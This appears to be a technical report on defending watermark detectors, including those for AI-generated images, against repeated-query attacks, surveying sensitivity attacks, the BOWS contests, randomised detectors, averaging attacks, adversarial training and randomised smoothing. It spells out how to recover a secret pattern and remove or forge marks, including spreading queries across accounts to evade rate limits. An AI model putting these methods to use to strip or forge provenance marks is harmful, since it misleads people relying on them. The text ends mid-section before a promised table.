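# Protecting watermark detectors against attackers who query them repeatedly

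## How a watermark detector works and how repeated queries can defeat it

A digital watermark is a signal that a publisher or software company hides in a picture, recording or text so that a program can detect it later. People should not notice the mark, and it should survive ordinary handling such as compression. Early research dealt mostly with copyright. For instance, a DVD player could check for the mark and refuse to play a film to someone without the rights to it. Recent interest comes from generative AI, because governments want companies to make AI-generated content identifiable.

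A watermark detector is a program that takes an input and classifies it as "marked" or "not marked". A company can keep its detector private, but then nobody else can check for the watermark, and companies have begun to open theirs. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) point out that Google already gives the public access to the detector for SynthID, the watermark in the output of its Gemini models. They expect public detectors to become the norm.

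A query is one input to the detector together with the answer it returns. With enough queries, an attacker can work out the boundary between what the detector labels as watermarked and unwatermarked, then use it to remove or forge the watermark. This is called an oracle attack because cryptographers use "oracle" to mean a system that returns answers without revealing how it produces them.

### What the detector computes

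To a computer, an image is a list of N numbers, so every image is a point in a space with N dimensions. The detector splits this space into a marked region and an unmarked one, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. The detector is therefore a two-class classifier, like a spam filter, and *SurFree* (2020), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, describes it as one.

The easiest design to reason about is the correlation detector, which Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, use as their illustration. The owner draws a secret random pattern w of +1s and −1s and adds it to the image. To test an image y, the detector multiplies each value by the matching value of the pattern and takes the average:

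score = (y · w) / N = (y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + y_N w_N) / N

In an unmarked image, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. Adding the mark raises the score by exactly 1. The detector compares the score with a threshold, and the boundary between marked and unmarked results is a flat surface perpendicular to w.

The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked inputs that the detector wrongly calls marked. Suppose a grey image has 512 by 512 pixels, so N = 262,144, and its pixel values vary independently around zero (the detector can subtract the average) with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. This is a simplification, because neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other. Under these assumptions, the score of an unmarked image has a standard deviation of 50/√N, about 0.1. An unmarked image exceeds a threshold of 0.46, or 4.75 standard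 deviations, about once in a million times. Marked images score 1 on average, so the detector hardly ever misses one. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, also use a false-alarm rate of one in a million. They argue that a modest rate that holds under every attack is worth far more than a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that holds only under a few kinds of image processing.

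Researchers usually measure the damage to an image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For images with 256 grey levels, it is 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change), in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by one level gives 48 dB, and by eight levels gives 30 dB. PSNR is a crude measure of visible damage. In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) shifted a photograph sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, and the PSNR fell to 19.84 dB. A copy with plainly visible blemishes in the sky had a PSNR of 30.83 dB.

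An attacker who knows the secret pattern w can lower the example image's score from 1 to the threshold by shifting each pixel about half a grey level against the pattern, which keeps the PSNR above 53 dB. Without w, the attacker can only add random noise. To move the score as far, that noise would need a standard deviation of about 275 grey levels, which is more than the whole scale from black to white.

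### Why one answer gives so much away

Suppose an image has only four values, y = (3, 1, 2, 1), and the secret pattern is w = (+1, −1, +1, +1). The score is (3 − 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.25. With a threshold of 1.2 the detector returns "marked", but only just. Now lower one value at a time by 1 and put the others back:

| Value lowered by 1 | New score | Answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
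| First | 1.00 | not marked | w₁ is +1 |
| Second | 1.50 | marked | w₂ is −1 |
| Third | 1.00 | not marked | w₃ is +1 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | not marked | w₄ is +1 |

Four queries recover the whole pattern, while guessing complete patterns could take up to 2⁴ = 16 tries. For the 512 by 512 image, the number of possible patterns has almost 79,000 digits, but the attack needs only about 262,000 queries. Roughly N queries is also the minimum for recovering a random pattern of N signs in full, because the pattern contains N bits of information and each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit.

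The attack depends on starting close to the boundary. If the image had scored 3, all four answers would have been "marked" and the attacker would have learned nothing. To get close, an attacker can search between a marked and an unmarked image, halving the remaining gap with each query, so twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. Patterns whose values differ in size as well as in sign take several queries per value, but the total still grows in proportion to N. For spread-spectrum watermarks, which include the correlation scheme, *New sensitivity analysis attack* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2005) gives an algorithm that needs at most n + 1 detector operations for a signal with n components.

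N can also be small. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) considers watermarks in computer code, where a file may have only 10 to 30 places to hide one. An attacker who alters one place at a time and checks the detector after each change needs roughly that many queries. A rough estimate of the pattern is also often enough to spoil the watermark in a single image. Gesny and Giboulot allowed their yes-or-no attack 2,000 queries per image, on images of about a million pixels, and limited the search to the lowest 1.25% of frequencies.

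### What attackers want and what they can see

The least ambitious attack is removal, in which the attacker has one marked item and wants a version that looks the same but that the detector passes as unmarked. Learning the mark itself takes more queries, but the attacker can then strip it from every other item made with the same secret. It also allows forgery, which means putting a valid watermark on content that should not carry it, for instance to pass off a real photograph as AI-generated. With a correlation detector, forgery is no harder than removal once w is known, because the attacker simply adds the pattern instead of subtracting it.

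The difficulty of the attack depends on what the detector returns. If it returns the score, the attacker no longer needs to be near the boundary. In the four-value example, lowering the first value by 1 moves the score from 1.25 to 1.00 wherever the threshold lies, and this change reveals both the size and the sign of w₁. A detector that returns only yes or no reveals a change in the score only when the score crosses the threshold.

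Queries can be sequential, with each depending on earlier answers, as in the halving search, or batched, with all of them fixed in advance, like the four rows of the table once the starting image is known. Lee and Chang stress that although public services usually limit how many queries one account may make, an attacker can spread a batch over many accounts and send it in parallel, which a sequential search doesn't allow.

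Some attackers have no access to the detector. They can compress the image, run it through another generative model, or use a substitute judge that rates, for example, image quality. Gesny and Giboulot call this last setting the "oracle scenario". In most of the watermarking literature, and in the rest of this report, "oracle" means the detector itself.

### From the sensitivity attack to the BOWS contests

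Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz published the idea behind the four-value example in 1997, and it became known as the sensitivity attack. Many business plans of the time involved giving the public the detector as a sealed box, so in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998) Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked more generally whether someone could deduce the secret from the box's behaviour, and how much work that would take.

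At first the attack mainly threatened spread-spectrum schemes. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) removed that limit. Its method can remove or forge marks using only the detector's yes-or-no answers, without assuming anything about how the detector works. To remove a mark, the attacker starts from the marked image, moves in some direction until the answer flips, and measures the distance travelled. By comparing the distances for slightly different directions, the attacker can estimate how the detector's boundary slopes and curves nearby. Newton's method, a standard technique for finding a minimum, uses those estimates to choose a better direction. If the boundary is flat, one round finds the smallest change that removes the mark. For other shapes, the method is guaranteed to find the smallest change only if the boundary is convex, but Quiring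 and colleagues note that the attack has also worked against polynomial and even fractal boundaries.

The first BOWS contest ("Break Our Watermarking System"), a public test of such attacks, opened on 15 December 2005 with three marked grey images of 512 by 512 pixels and an online detector. Participants had to make the mark undetectable in all three images while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for three months, then published it and left the detector running for three more. Westfeld found that random noise strong enough to remove the mark left the images at 17 to 20 dB, visibly ruined. Craver, Atakli and Yu won the secret phase with an average of 39.22 dB, as they describe in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007). Westfeld won the open phase with a refined sensitivity attack that reached 58.07 dB after about 100,000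 queries per image and changed no pixel by more than four grey levels.

The query count fits the theory well. The watermark used 49,152 frequency values in each image, and Westfeld made about two queries per value. The time the attack needed depended heavily on the contest's rules. The organisers first allowed 40 queries a day from one internet address, so 100,000 queries would have taken almost seven years. In January they raised the limit to 5,000, which cut the time to 20 days.

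Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, got round the query limit by finding the secret key. The key was a small number, and they found it by trying keys for nine days on a shared computer. They could then run their own copy of the detector, and they tested the blind Newton attack on it using only its yes-or-no answers. One round gave between 56.3 and 58.2 dB, slightly better than the 53.5 to 56.9 dB they got by using the key directly, with a shortcut that they admit was not optimal.

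A second contest, BOWS-2, tested a scheme called Broken Arrows, whose designers had built in several defences against queries. The contest first limited attackers to 30 queries a day, then removed the limit. In the last stage, attackers had the published method and 10,000 images carrying the same mark.

### The same problem in machine learning

While watermark researchers were studying sensitivity attacks, others were learning to fool spam filters and image classifiers, and the two groups paid little attention to each other. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) compares their problems. Here, f is a learned classifier, g is a watermark detector, t is the change the attacker makes, and d(t) is the size of that change.

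| Aim | Against a classifier f | Against a watermark detector g |
|---|---|---|
| Change the verdict on one item | Evasion: make d(t) as small as possible, subject to f(x + t) = the class the attacker wants | Removal: make d(t) as small as possible, subject to g(x̃ + t) = "not marked", where x̃ is the marked item |
| Copy the decision rule | Model extraction: build f̂ so that the share of inputs with f̂(x) ≠ f(x) goes to zero | Watermark estimation: build ĝ so that the share of inputs with ĝ(x) ≠ g(x) goes to zero |

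The two problems in each row have the same form, so a method that uses only inputs and answers can be transferred from one to the other. This had in effect already happened by accident. *SurFree* notes that HopSkipJump, an attack on image classifiers, is very similar to the older blind Newton attack, and that the watermarking literature had all the ingredients of today's attacks from 1997 onwards. Quiring and colleagues deliberately transferred one attack and two defences in case studies.

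They admit that the match is imperfect. A learned boundary has to fit the training data, while a watermark designer can put the boundary almost anywhere as long as detection stays reliable. A watermark defence that needs a completely new boundary may therefore be no use to a classifier. Leaks also have different consequences. An attacker who sees a classifier's parameters or part of its training data still has to carry out an attack, but one who holds the original image or the watermark has already succeeded. Each field also has its own attacks, such as averaging many marked images to reveal the pattern, or poisoning the data from which a classifier learns.

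The point about boundaries has weakened since 2018. Many current watermarks use neural networks trained on images, so their boundaries also come from training data. Gesny and Giboulot add that these detectors have no real secret key, and that anyone who obtains the network can easily remove or copy the mark. These systems resemble classifiers more than the schemes Quiring and colleagues had in mind did.

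### What a fair test of a defence looks like

A defence should be judged against an informed attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it, but lacks the secret key. Stopping past attacks is a weaker test because it is easy to design a defence that does so. Cryptographers have long assumed that everything except the key is public, which is known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

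BOWS gives a practical reason for the assumption. Craver and colleagues deliberately damaged images, one of them down to a PSNR of about 4 dB, and submitted them to the secret detector to see which ones it still classified as marked. They inferred which features the detector didn't use from the damage that didn't affect detection. This let them work out the watermark's transform and frequency band before the organisers published anything. They say that such guesswork by a person takes dozens of queries, while an automatic search takes hundreds or thousands. A defence that relies on keeping its design secret may therefore lose that secrecy early in the attack.

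Some researchers include informed attackers in their analysis. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017), in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, first study an attacker who is unaware of their defence, then one who knows about it and mixes in misleading queries. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, try to avoid relying on particular attacks by using a statistical bound on how accurately an attacker can estimate the watermark from the detector's answers. Such a bound is more informative than a list of failed attacks, but it applies only to the detector and signals described by the model.

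Whether an attack succeeds is a poor measure on its own, because anybody can remove a watermark by destroying the image, and a detector that answered at random would reveal nothing but be useless. Three other measures are more informative. The first is the number of queries an attack needs, which determines how much time and money and how many accounts it takes. The second is the visible damage to the item, usually measured in PSNR. The third is the harm to honest users from false alarms, missed marks, and refusals or wrong answers that the defence itself causes. Even a low error rate can affect many items. At one false alarm in a million, a service that checks a billion unmarked images a day wrongly labels about a thousand of them.

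## Randomising the detector's answers

Every attack described so far needs a sharp boundary. In the four-value example, lowering one value by 1 either flipped the answer or didn't, so a single query revealed the sign of one part of the pattern. Suppose the detector instead answers partly at random near the boundary, where attackers have to work. A flip may then come from the attacker's change or from chance, and the attacker can't tell which from one query. Honest users would hardly notice, because ordinary marked and unmarked media lie well away from the boundary.

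Each query gives away at most one bit of information. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) proposed a way to reduce this amount by orders of magnitude.

### A random band around the threshold

Linnartz, Maes, Kalker and colleagues described a detailed design in *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a patent they filed for the electronics company Philips in May 1998. The detector has two thresholds, y₁ and y₂. It always answers "marked" if the score is above y₂ and "not marked" if the score is below y₁. Between the thresholds, it answers at random.

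Tossing a fair coin throughout the band would leave two sharp edges. An attacker who slowly weakens a marked image would see the first "not marked" soon after the score dropped below y₂, which gives that edge away. The inventors therefore let the probability of "marked" rise smoothly with the score y, and found that a raised cosine worked best:

P(marked) = ½ − ½ cos(π (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁))

They don't explain why, but Fisher information suggests a reason. It measures how precisely an answer lets someone estimate an unknown quantity, here the score. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, it equals the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). If p rises in a straight line, the information grows without limit towards the edges of the band, where a rare answer reveals a lot. With the raised cosine, it is π²/(y₂ − y₁)² everywhere in the band, so the attacker gains nothing by targeting particular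 scores within it. No other rising curve has a lower maximum. The information also falls with the square of the band's width, so doubling the width means the attacker needs four times as many queries for the same precision.

In the same 512 by 512 image, with a band from 0.46 to 0.66, changing one pixel by 100 grey levels moves the score by about 0.0004. In the middle of the band, this shifts the chance that the detector answers "marked" from 50% to 50.3%. An attacker would need to repeat the query roughly 250,000 times to be 99% sure which way the score moved, whereas one query was enough without the band. This supports the inventors' claim that the band increases the attacker's work by several orders of magnitude.

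However, the band protects much better against small probes than against large ones, and an attacker can change many pixels at once. Shifting every pixel up or down by 50 levels at random typically moves the score by about 0.1, which is half the width of the band, and the detector's answer then carries information about the whole pattern.

### Detectors that read random parts of the signal

A detector can also choose at random which parts of the signal to read. The Philips patent mentions using, for example, 60% of the pixels. Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005), in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, went further: their detector computes the correlation on many random subsets and reports the median. Quiring and colleagues write such schemes as

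g(x) = T(G₁(x), G₂(x), …, G_k(x))

where each Gᵢ is a detector that reads its own random subset of the input x, and T combines the k scores into one verdict.

Venkatesan and Jakubowski wanted to stop an attacker who builds an artificial image with a few enormous values and guesses the signs of the watermark there. With an ordinary correlation detector, a correct guess produces a high score. They tested this attack on ten images, using 500 subsets that each contained 1.25% of the watermarked values. When the attacker had guessed ten signs correctly, the average correlation was close to 1, which would have confirmed the guess, but the median stayed close to 0.

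A subset of that size has about a 12% chance of containing at least one of the ten altered values, so most subsets, and therefore the median, are unaffected. The attacker has to alter 55 values before half of the subsets contain one. This agrees well with the experiments, where the attack succeeded completely only with 64 to 128 values. Trying every combination of just 32 signs requires 2³² calls, which would take more than 13 years if the detector waited a tenth of a second before each answer, as the paper suggests.

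These figures apply to an attacker who has to guess many signs at once. The sensitivity attack avoids this guessing by starting near the boundary, where a small change can alter the detector's answer. Venkatesan and Jakubowski argue that such an attacker would also learn little from comparing answers if the detector chose new subsets for every query, perhaps with a hardware noise source. Later work disputed this part of their argument.

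Machine learning has a very similar defence. An ensemble combines several classifiers, each trained on a random selection of the features, as f(x) = E(F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_k(x)), where E is again a rule for combining scores. The attacker has to fool several classifiers at once and doesn't know which features count. But an ensemble trained only once always gives the same answer to the same input, so its boundary is still fixed, though more complicated in shape. A watermark detector that holds the pattern w can draw new subsets for each query without retraining.

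### Adding noise to the input

A classifier can randomise its answers more easily by adding a little fresh noise to each input before judging it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, did this with one line of code. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. It lowered a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 76.13% to 75.47%. The average success rate of six attacks, each with 20,000 queries, fell from 87.9% to 10.0%. The success rate of HopSkipJump, which uses only the classifier's verdicts and is closely related to the blind Newton attack, fell from 99.6% to 8.4%.

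The assumption that the noise affects attackers more than honest users held in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The noise changed the verdict on 2.1% of ordinary test images, but on about 25% of attackers' queries.

For a correlation detector, noise on the input has nearly the same effect as a random band. Noise of 2.5 grey levels per pixel adds a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of about 0.005, which blurs the threshold over a narrow range. The benefit depends on how far the attacker's probes move the score. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, express this as a general rule based on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's step. For attacks that estimate the slope of the classifier's score, their limit on the number of queries grows in proportion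 to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, noise as large as the attacker's step multiplies the limit by about 6, and noise ten times as large as the step multiplies it by about 230.

This result is weaker than it looks as a defence, because it is an upper limit on the queries that a particular kind of attack needs and doesn't rule out an attack that needs far fewer. In experiments on CIFAR-10, one slope-estimating attack almost never failed when the noise and the step were both 0.01. Qin and colleagues say that Byun and colleagues overestimated the effect of small noise for this reason.

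On ImageNet, raising the attacker's step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%, because a long step gives a poor estimate of the slope of a curved function. A simple watermark detector's correlation score is a linear function of the image, so a longer step doesn't make the attacker's estimate of its slope worse.

Research on such defences has continued with *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). All three defend against attacks that use the classifier's scores, but a watermark detector can keep its score private.

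### Averaging gives the attacker a new boundary

The main objection to randomness comes from El Choubassi and Moulin, who at first favoured it. Their paper *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) proposed a randomised detector to strengthen spread-spectrum watermarks, but in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007) they published a successful attack on detectors of this kind. *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009) gives a general procedure and concludes that randomness isn't the ultimate answer.

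They argue that a randomised detector is equivalent to an ordinary one. For any input, it has a fixed probability of answering "marked". The inputs for which this probability is exactly 50% form a surface that doesn't move, however unpredictable the individual answers are. An attacker who sends each input many times and takes the majority answer is in effect querying a deterministic detector with that surface as its boundary. Quiring and colleagues call it a surrogate boundary.

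In the Philips design, the probability depends only on the correlation score, so the surrogate boundary lies where the score is halfway between y₁ and y₂. It is flat and perpendicular to w, like the original boundary. It lies at a different distance from the marked image, but its direction still reveals the pattern.

Suppose the detector flips 30% of its answers at random, and an attacker repeats a query n times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the answers are flips, which is 20 percentage points more than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of this is below exp(−2n(0.2)²). At n = 58 this bound is just under 1%. The inequality overestimates the number of repeats needed, and an exact calculation shows that 31 are enough. The table applies the Hoeffding bound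 to other flip rates and to an image with 262,144 values, assuming one majority answer per value.

| Answers flipped | Repeats for an error below 1% | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 3.9 million |
| 30% | 58 | 15 million |
| 40% | 231 | 61 million |
| 45% | 922 | 242 million |
| 49% | 23,026 | 6 billion |

A 1% error rate leaves about 2,600 wrong signs in the recovered pattern, which hardly matters when the other 259,500 are right. At the later BOWS limit of 5,000 queries a day, a single user would need 52 days if the detector flipped no answers and more than eight years if it flipped 30% of them. But an attacker can send the repeated queries as a batch, and splitting them among 58 accounts brings the time back to 52 days.

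The bottom rows describe small probes in a smooth band fairly well, since answers on both sides of the surrogate boundary are close to 50–50 there. They also show how often a defender would have to flip answers. At a flip rate of 49%, the detector is almost worthless to anyone who queries it only once.

Byun and colleagues tested averaging on their own defence, using HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. They point out that averaging wastes queries. With a total of 10,000 queries, the ordinary attack succeeded on 22.7% of images, while a version that repeated every query five times succeeded on 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, however, averaging helped the attacker. The ordinary attack reached 31.0%, and a version with 20 repeats reached 46.6%. That is still well below the 89.2% that the attack achieved against the undefended classifier with just 10,000 queries, so the noise still gave some protection.

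Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of averaging varies greatly between attacks. Square Attack, which tries square-shaped changes and keeps those that improve the score, failed on 35.3% of ImageNet images without averaging and 17.1% with ten repeats, using 10,000 queries in total in both cases. Two slope-estimating attacks did slightly worse with repeats, because they had fewer queries left to improve the image. When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and number of repeats for each attack, as an informed attacker would, Square Attack failed on only 10.1% of images against a second ImageNet classifier with input noise. The defence was much weaker here than in Byun's tests, where attacks succeeded 10% of the time on average, although the two teams used different attacks and different limits on the damage to the image.

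Byun and colleagues also reply on theoretical grounds that averaging a non-linear classifier's outputs over many noisy inputs doesn't give its output on the clean input. For example, F(x) = x·x is 0 at zero, but its average is about 15 with noise of 0.01 on an image of 150,528 values. This is correct, but the attacker doesn't need the noise-free value, because they only have to get past the system in use, which adds noise too. The average describes that noisy system accurately, including where its answers change from mostly one class to mostly the other.

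Noise also helps little if the attacker has another source of information. Byun and colleagues tried an attack that took its search directions from substitute classifiers, and noise alone didn't stop it effectively. Adding adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, lowered the attack's success rate to 42.4%.

### Always giving the same answer to the same input

The Philips inventors had anticipated repeated queries. They proposed feeding the random generator a seed, a starting number that the detector computes from the image with a hash function. The same image then always gets the same answer. In their example, an attacker sends the same image 100 times. A detector without a seed might answer "marked" 90 times and "not marked" 10 times, which shows where the image lies in the band. A seeded detector gives 100 identical answers. If the hash also depends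 on a secret key, an informed attacker can't predict the answer by computing the seed.

This stops exact repeats, but the attacker can send near-copies instead. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the score in the running example by about 0.000004, which is too little to matter for detection, but it changes the hash, so the detector draws a new random number. The image has about 500,000 such neighbours, and the calculation above needed only 58 repeats. Averaging the detector's answers over the neighbours gives the same surrogate boundary as before.

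The defender could use a coarser hash that ignores small changes, so that near-copies get the same answer. But the detector is then deterministic again, and the attacker can look for the sharp edges where the answer jumps between groups of similar images. Because the boundary is now jagged, finding its overall slope takes more work. Tondi and colleagues consider this a weak protection as well, since an attacker can follow the general outline of an intricate boundary and average out a random one.

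Fixed answers also make some removals easier. For an image four-fifths of the way up the band, a detector with the raised cosine answers "not marked" just under 10% of the time. An attacker who tries slightly different copies will need about ten on average to find one that passes as unmarked. With fresh randomness, a later check would still catch that copy about nine times out of ten, but a seeded detector calls it unmarked every time, as long as nobody alters the file.

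### Combining a random region with an irregular boundary

An attacker can also ignore the random region and work at its outer edges, where the answers become reliable again. Quiring and Schöttle (2014) tried to prevent this in *On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* by giving the region non-parametric edges, such as fractals, which can't be described by a few numbers for the attacker to estimate. Such a boundary is weak without the random region because every answer near it is reliable.

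They tested the combination against the blind Newton attack and an older attack by Ton Kalker. It protected the watermark better than an irregular boundary alone, and about as well as a random threshold alone. Its only advantage over the random threshold was therefore that it blocked attacks on the outer edges. El Choubassi and Moulin's argument still applies inside the region, since each input there has a fixed probability of being called marked, whatever the shape of the edges. Four years later, Quiring and colleagues themselves warned that surrogate boundaries defeat random regions, and advised great care in using random regions for machine learning.

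### The cost to honest users

Some honest users will submit inputs that fall in the random band, and the band's position determines which users these are. The correlation detector in the running example had a single threshold of 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. If the band runs from 0.26 up to that threshold, about 0.4% of unmarked images fall inside it. With the raised cosine, the false-alarm rate rises to about one in 3,000. A service that checks a billion unmarked images a day would then wrongly label about 350,000 of them as watermarked, compared with a thousand under the single threshold.

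If the band lies above the threshold, from 0.46 to 0.66, false alarms don't increase, but the watermark becomes less robust. If compression or editing has weakened a marked image to a score of 0.56, the old detector would always detect the watermark, but the new one misses it half the time. When the detector uses fresh randomness for each query, the image's owner can submit it again and compare the answers, just as an attacker would, but a seeded detector repeats the same wrong answer every time it receives that file.

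Narrow bands reduce accuracy much less. Input noise of 2.5 grey levels blurs the score by only 0.005 and has almost no effect on this detector's error rates. That blur is also tiny compared with the 0.1 by which an attacker can move the score in a single large probe. Learned classifiers are more sensitive to noise. With noise of 0.02, the classifiers of Byun and colleagues were 2.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet and 3.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than without noise.

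In their paper on detection games, El Choubassi and Moulin work out how much reliability a designer must give up for a given gain in security. Their detector weighs each value of the signal according to an assumed statistical distribution of image values. Detection is most reliable when the assumption is accurate, but the detector is then very sensitive to certain small values, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. A deliberately inaccurate assumption reduces it. El Choubassi and Moulin had earlier used the same kind of mismatch to construct randomised detectors.

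The error exponent β measures reliability. For a signal of n values, the probability of error is at most e^(−nβ). J measures leakage, as the Fisher information about one watermark value that an attacker gets from each measurement with the best choice of test signals. The designer sets a minimum for β and then picks the detector with the smallest J.

In their image example, the most reliable detector has β = 0.00699 and J = 3,183. Reducing β by 0.9% cuts J to 1,204, and reducing it by 5.9% cuts J to about 412. For a signal of 2,000 values, the larger reduction raises the upper limit on the error probability from 0.8 to 1.9 in a million. This trade-off favours the defender, but it delays the attacker only to a limited extent. After a large number ρ of measurements per value, the variance of the attacker's estimate can fall as low as 1/(ρJ), so an attacker can offset a roughly eightfold reduction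 in J by taking about eight times as many measurements.

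## Training and shaping the detector to resist small changes

Since attackers can average randomness away, another approach is to let them find the boundary but move it so far from marked images that crossing it spoils them. In the 512 by 512 example, the shortest way out of the marked region changes each pixel by about half a grey level, which is too little to notice. If it took 20 grey levels, even an attacker who knew everything about the detector would visibly damage the picture by crossing the boundary.

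Machine-learning researchers have tried to gain this distance by training the detector on altered images, while earlier watermarking researchers used geometry to choose the shape of the boundary directly.

### Learning to embed and read a mark

Many recent image watermarks use two neural networks. The encoder E takes an image x and a message m, which is a string of bits, and produces the marked image E(x, m). The decoder D takes any image and returns a string of bits. The detector compares this string with the owner's message and outputs "marked" if the share of matching bits, called the bit accuracy, is above a threshold. The string decoded from an unmarked image matches about half of the message's bits by chance. With a 30-bit message, more than 25 bits match about three times in 100,000.

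Developers train the embedding network and the decoder together. At each step they embed random messages in a batch of images, have the decoder read them back, and adjust both networks to reduce a total loss. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, write the usual loss as a weighted sum of four terms. The first favours a strong mark by penalising misread bits. The other three favour a faint mark by penalising differences in pixel values, differences that people would notice, and anything that lets a third network tell marked images from originals.

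A mark trained only in this way may not survive compression or editing. Developers therefore insert a layer between the encoder and the decoder that randomly distorts each marked image with, for example, noise, blur or JPEG compression. HiDDeN, an influential system from 2018, uses this method. StegaStamp adds perspective changes to imitate printing a picture and photographing the print.

A decoder that resists such edits may still fail against changes an attacker has chosen, because noise and compression aren't designed around how it detects the mark. Against the correlation detector, random noise had to be about 500 times as strong as a change that followed the secret pattern to have the same effect, so training on random noise will almost never include a change in the worst direction. Neural networks also have "blind spots" in their detection regions, which are places close to a marked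 image where the network fails to detect the mark. Gesny and Giboulot attribute these to finite training sets.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random distortion with the most harmful one that the developer can find. In its standard form, it looks for networks E and D that solve

min over E, D of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(D(E(x, m) + δ), m) ]

Here δ is the change to the marked image, r is the largest change allowed, and the loss measures how badly the decoder misreads the message. The average runs over images and messages. Each round of training has three steps:

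1. The developer embeds a random message in an image.
2. With both networks held fixed, a search looks for the worst δ. It starts from zero, calculates which small adjustment would raise the loss fastest, and makes that adjustment. If δ has grown beyond r, the search shrinks it back to the limit, and then repeats the process.
3. The developer adjusts the networks so that they read the message correctly despite this δ.

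The next round needs a new search, because the worst change for the old networks may be harmless to the new ones. Training therefore takes a lot of computation. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search finds a bad δ but not necessarily the worst one, and an attacker with a better search may still succeed.

The watermarking literature uses the term "adversarial training" loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, apply it to HiDDeN and StegaStamp, which train on simulated noise, compression and similar distortions. A watermark described as adversarially trained may therefore have been trained only on ordinary edits.

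Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, tested a version of this training that included deliberately chosen changes. They trained HiDDeN with 30-bit messages on 128 by 128 pixel images. For each training image, they randomly chose no change, one of four ordinary edits, or their own attack, which has full access to the decoder. The attack steers the decoder towards a random message. Flipping every bit would cause a larger error, but a detector could easily recognise it because a bit accuracy near zero is as suspicious as one near 100%.

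One experiment attacked the detector with an adapted version of HopSkipJump, using only the detector's yes-or-no answers. The attack starts from a copy that already passes as unmarked, such as a heavily compressed one, and makes it more like the marked image without crossing back over the boundary. It therefore always removes the mark, so the experiment measured how much the final copy differed from the marked image. Against a decoder without adversarial training, the largest change to any pixel after 30 queries averaged 3.2% of the pixel range, or about 8 grey levels. To remove nearly all marks, random noise needed a change of 10.9%, and JPEG compression 21.1%.

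Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of queries an attacker needed to reach the same image quality. But a moderate number of queries was still enough to keep the damage to the image low, and they called the defence insufficient. They used small images and an early network, so their figures may not apply to current systems.

### Smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing offers what adversarial training can't, a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried yet. The defender takes an existing detector h, adds fresh random noise to many copies of the image, and reports the majority verdict:

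g(x) = the answer that h(x + ε) gives most often, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

Here the defender does the averaging that the noise defences in the previous section left to the attacker. The surrogate boundary therefore becomes the official one, and g gives almost the same answer each time it is queried on the same input. The benefit comes from the boundary's shape, because a majority vote over a neighbourhood smooths out small blind spots.

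The majority vote also permits a calculation. If h answers "marked" for at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g answers "marked" for every image closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 97.7% of the copies are classified as marked, R is 2σ. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the boundary is flat and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. For a correlation detector, whose boundary is flat, R equals the distance to the boundary and smoothing changes nothing. Smoothing can help only where the boundary is irregular.

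In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply the method to image watermarks. The best of the three versions they tried calculates the bit accuracy of each noisy copy and compares the median with the detection threshold. If the share of copies below the threshold is less than Φ(−R/σ), no change smaller than R can remove the mark. A matching upper limit rules out forgery by small changes.

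The table shows what this means for a 128 by 128 pixel colour image, the size they used, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1. Distance and PSNR both depend on the sum of squared changes, so each R corresponds to one PSNR.

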